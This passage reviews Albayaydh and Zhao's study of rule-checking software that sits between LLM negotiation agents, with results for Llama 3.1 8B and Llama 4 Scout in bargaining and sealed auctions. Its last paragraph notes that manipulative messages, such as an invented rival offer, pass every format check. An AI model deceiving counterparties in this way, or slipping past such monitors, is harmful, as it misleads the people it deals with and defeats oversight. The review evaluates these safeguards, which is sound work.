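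Albayaydh and Zhao write such rules for two kinds of negotiation. In ordinary bargaining, every message must be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can move the deadline. In a sealed auction, no bidder may see another's bid before the close. Each bidder first submits a fingerprint of its bid, so it can't change the bid later.

A program sits between the agents and reads each message before delivery. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an explanation. If the message is valid but suspicious, the program delivers it with a flag. It also keeps a log of everything, which would be useful evidence in a dispute.

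One rule, meant to catch confused agents, bars an agent from making two offers in a row that are each worse for itself than the last, unless it gives a reason. The rule needs work because it also bars ordinary unexplained concessions, such as a buyer raising its offer from $80 to $85 and then to $90.

In a test of the system, two copies of a model divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One side valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other did the reverse. Giving each side the good it prefers yields 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The test used two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 negotiations in each condition. The table gives the average share of the maximum when the agents agreed, with the standard deviation in brackets.

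| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The checks made no clear difference to the average for either model. Albayaydh and Zhao's main claim is that the checks made results more consistent. The evidence is convincing for Llama 3.1, whose standard deviation fell by almost half, but the drop from 6.6 to 5.8 for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance. The fixed format seems to have helped Scout more than the checks did, but Scout still captured only about a third of the gain available beyond an even split.

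Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in agreement, compared with 90% and 93% in free conversation. Part of that gap came from the scoring software. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three supposed failures by Llama 3.1 and found that two were real agreements in which the agent hadn't written the word "accept" in the required way, so the corrected rate is 29 out of 30.

The auction shows more clearly what checking messages can miss. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 to the next, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding one's true value is always at least as good as any other bid. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 each time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

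Those errors cost nothing here, because any bid above 65 won at the same price. If a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item the bidder could have won at a profit of 10. If a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao infer that replacing the model behind an agent can change its conduct unnoticed, and argue that their checks are designed to catch this. But the checks were running during these auctions, and a bid of 75 breaks no rule. The researchers could tell that the bid was wrong only because they knew the bidder's private value.

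A checking program on the client's side could store that value and block any offer or payment beyond the client's limit. The software would then enforce a fixed limit, so there would be no need to test whether the negotiator respects it. The limit would still have to be right, because a block set at the wrong number would not have stopped the buyers in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game who overestimated their revenue.

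Message rules cannot be used to judge persuasion either. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that manipulation in ordinary language can pass every check, since a message can have the correct turn number and still contain an invented rival offer. They tested only copies of the same model against each other, and did not measure how much delay or cost the checks add. In a third task, three agents had to agree on an exact division of five jobs within six rounds, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. For now, the stronger case for protocol checks is that they establish what the agents offered and accepted, and leave a log that an examiner can use. The examiner would still need a test to determine whether the deal was good for the client.
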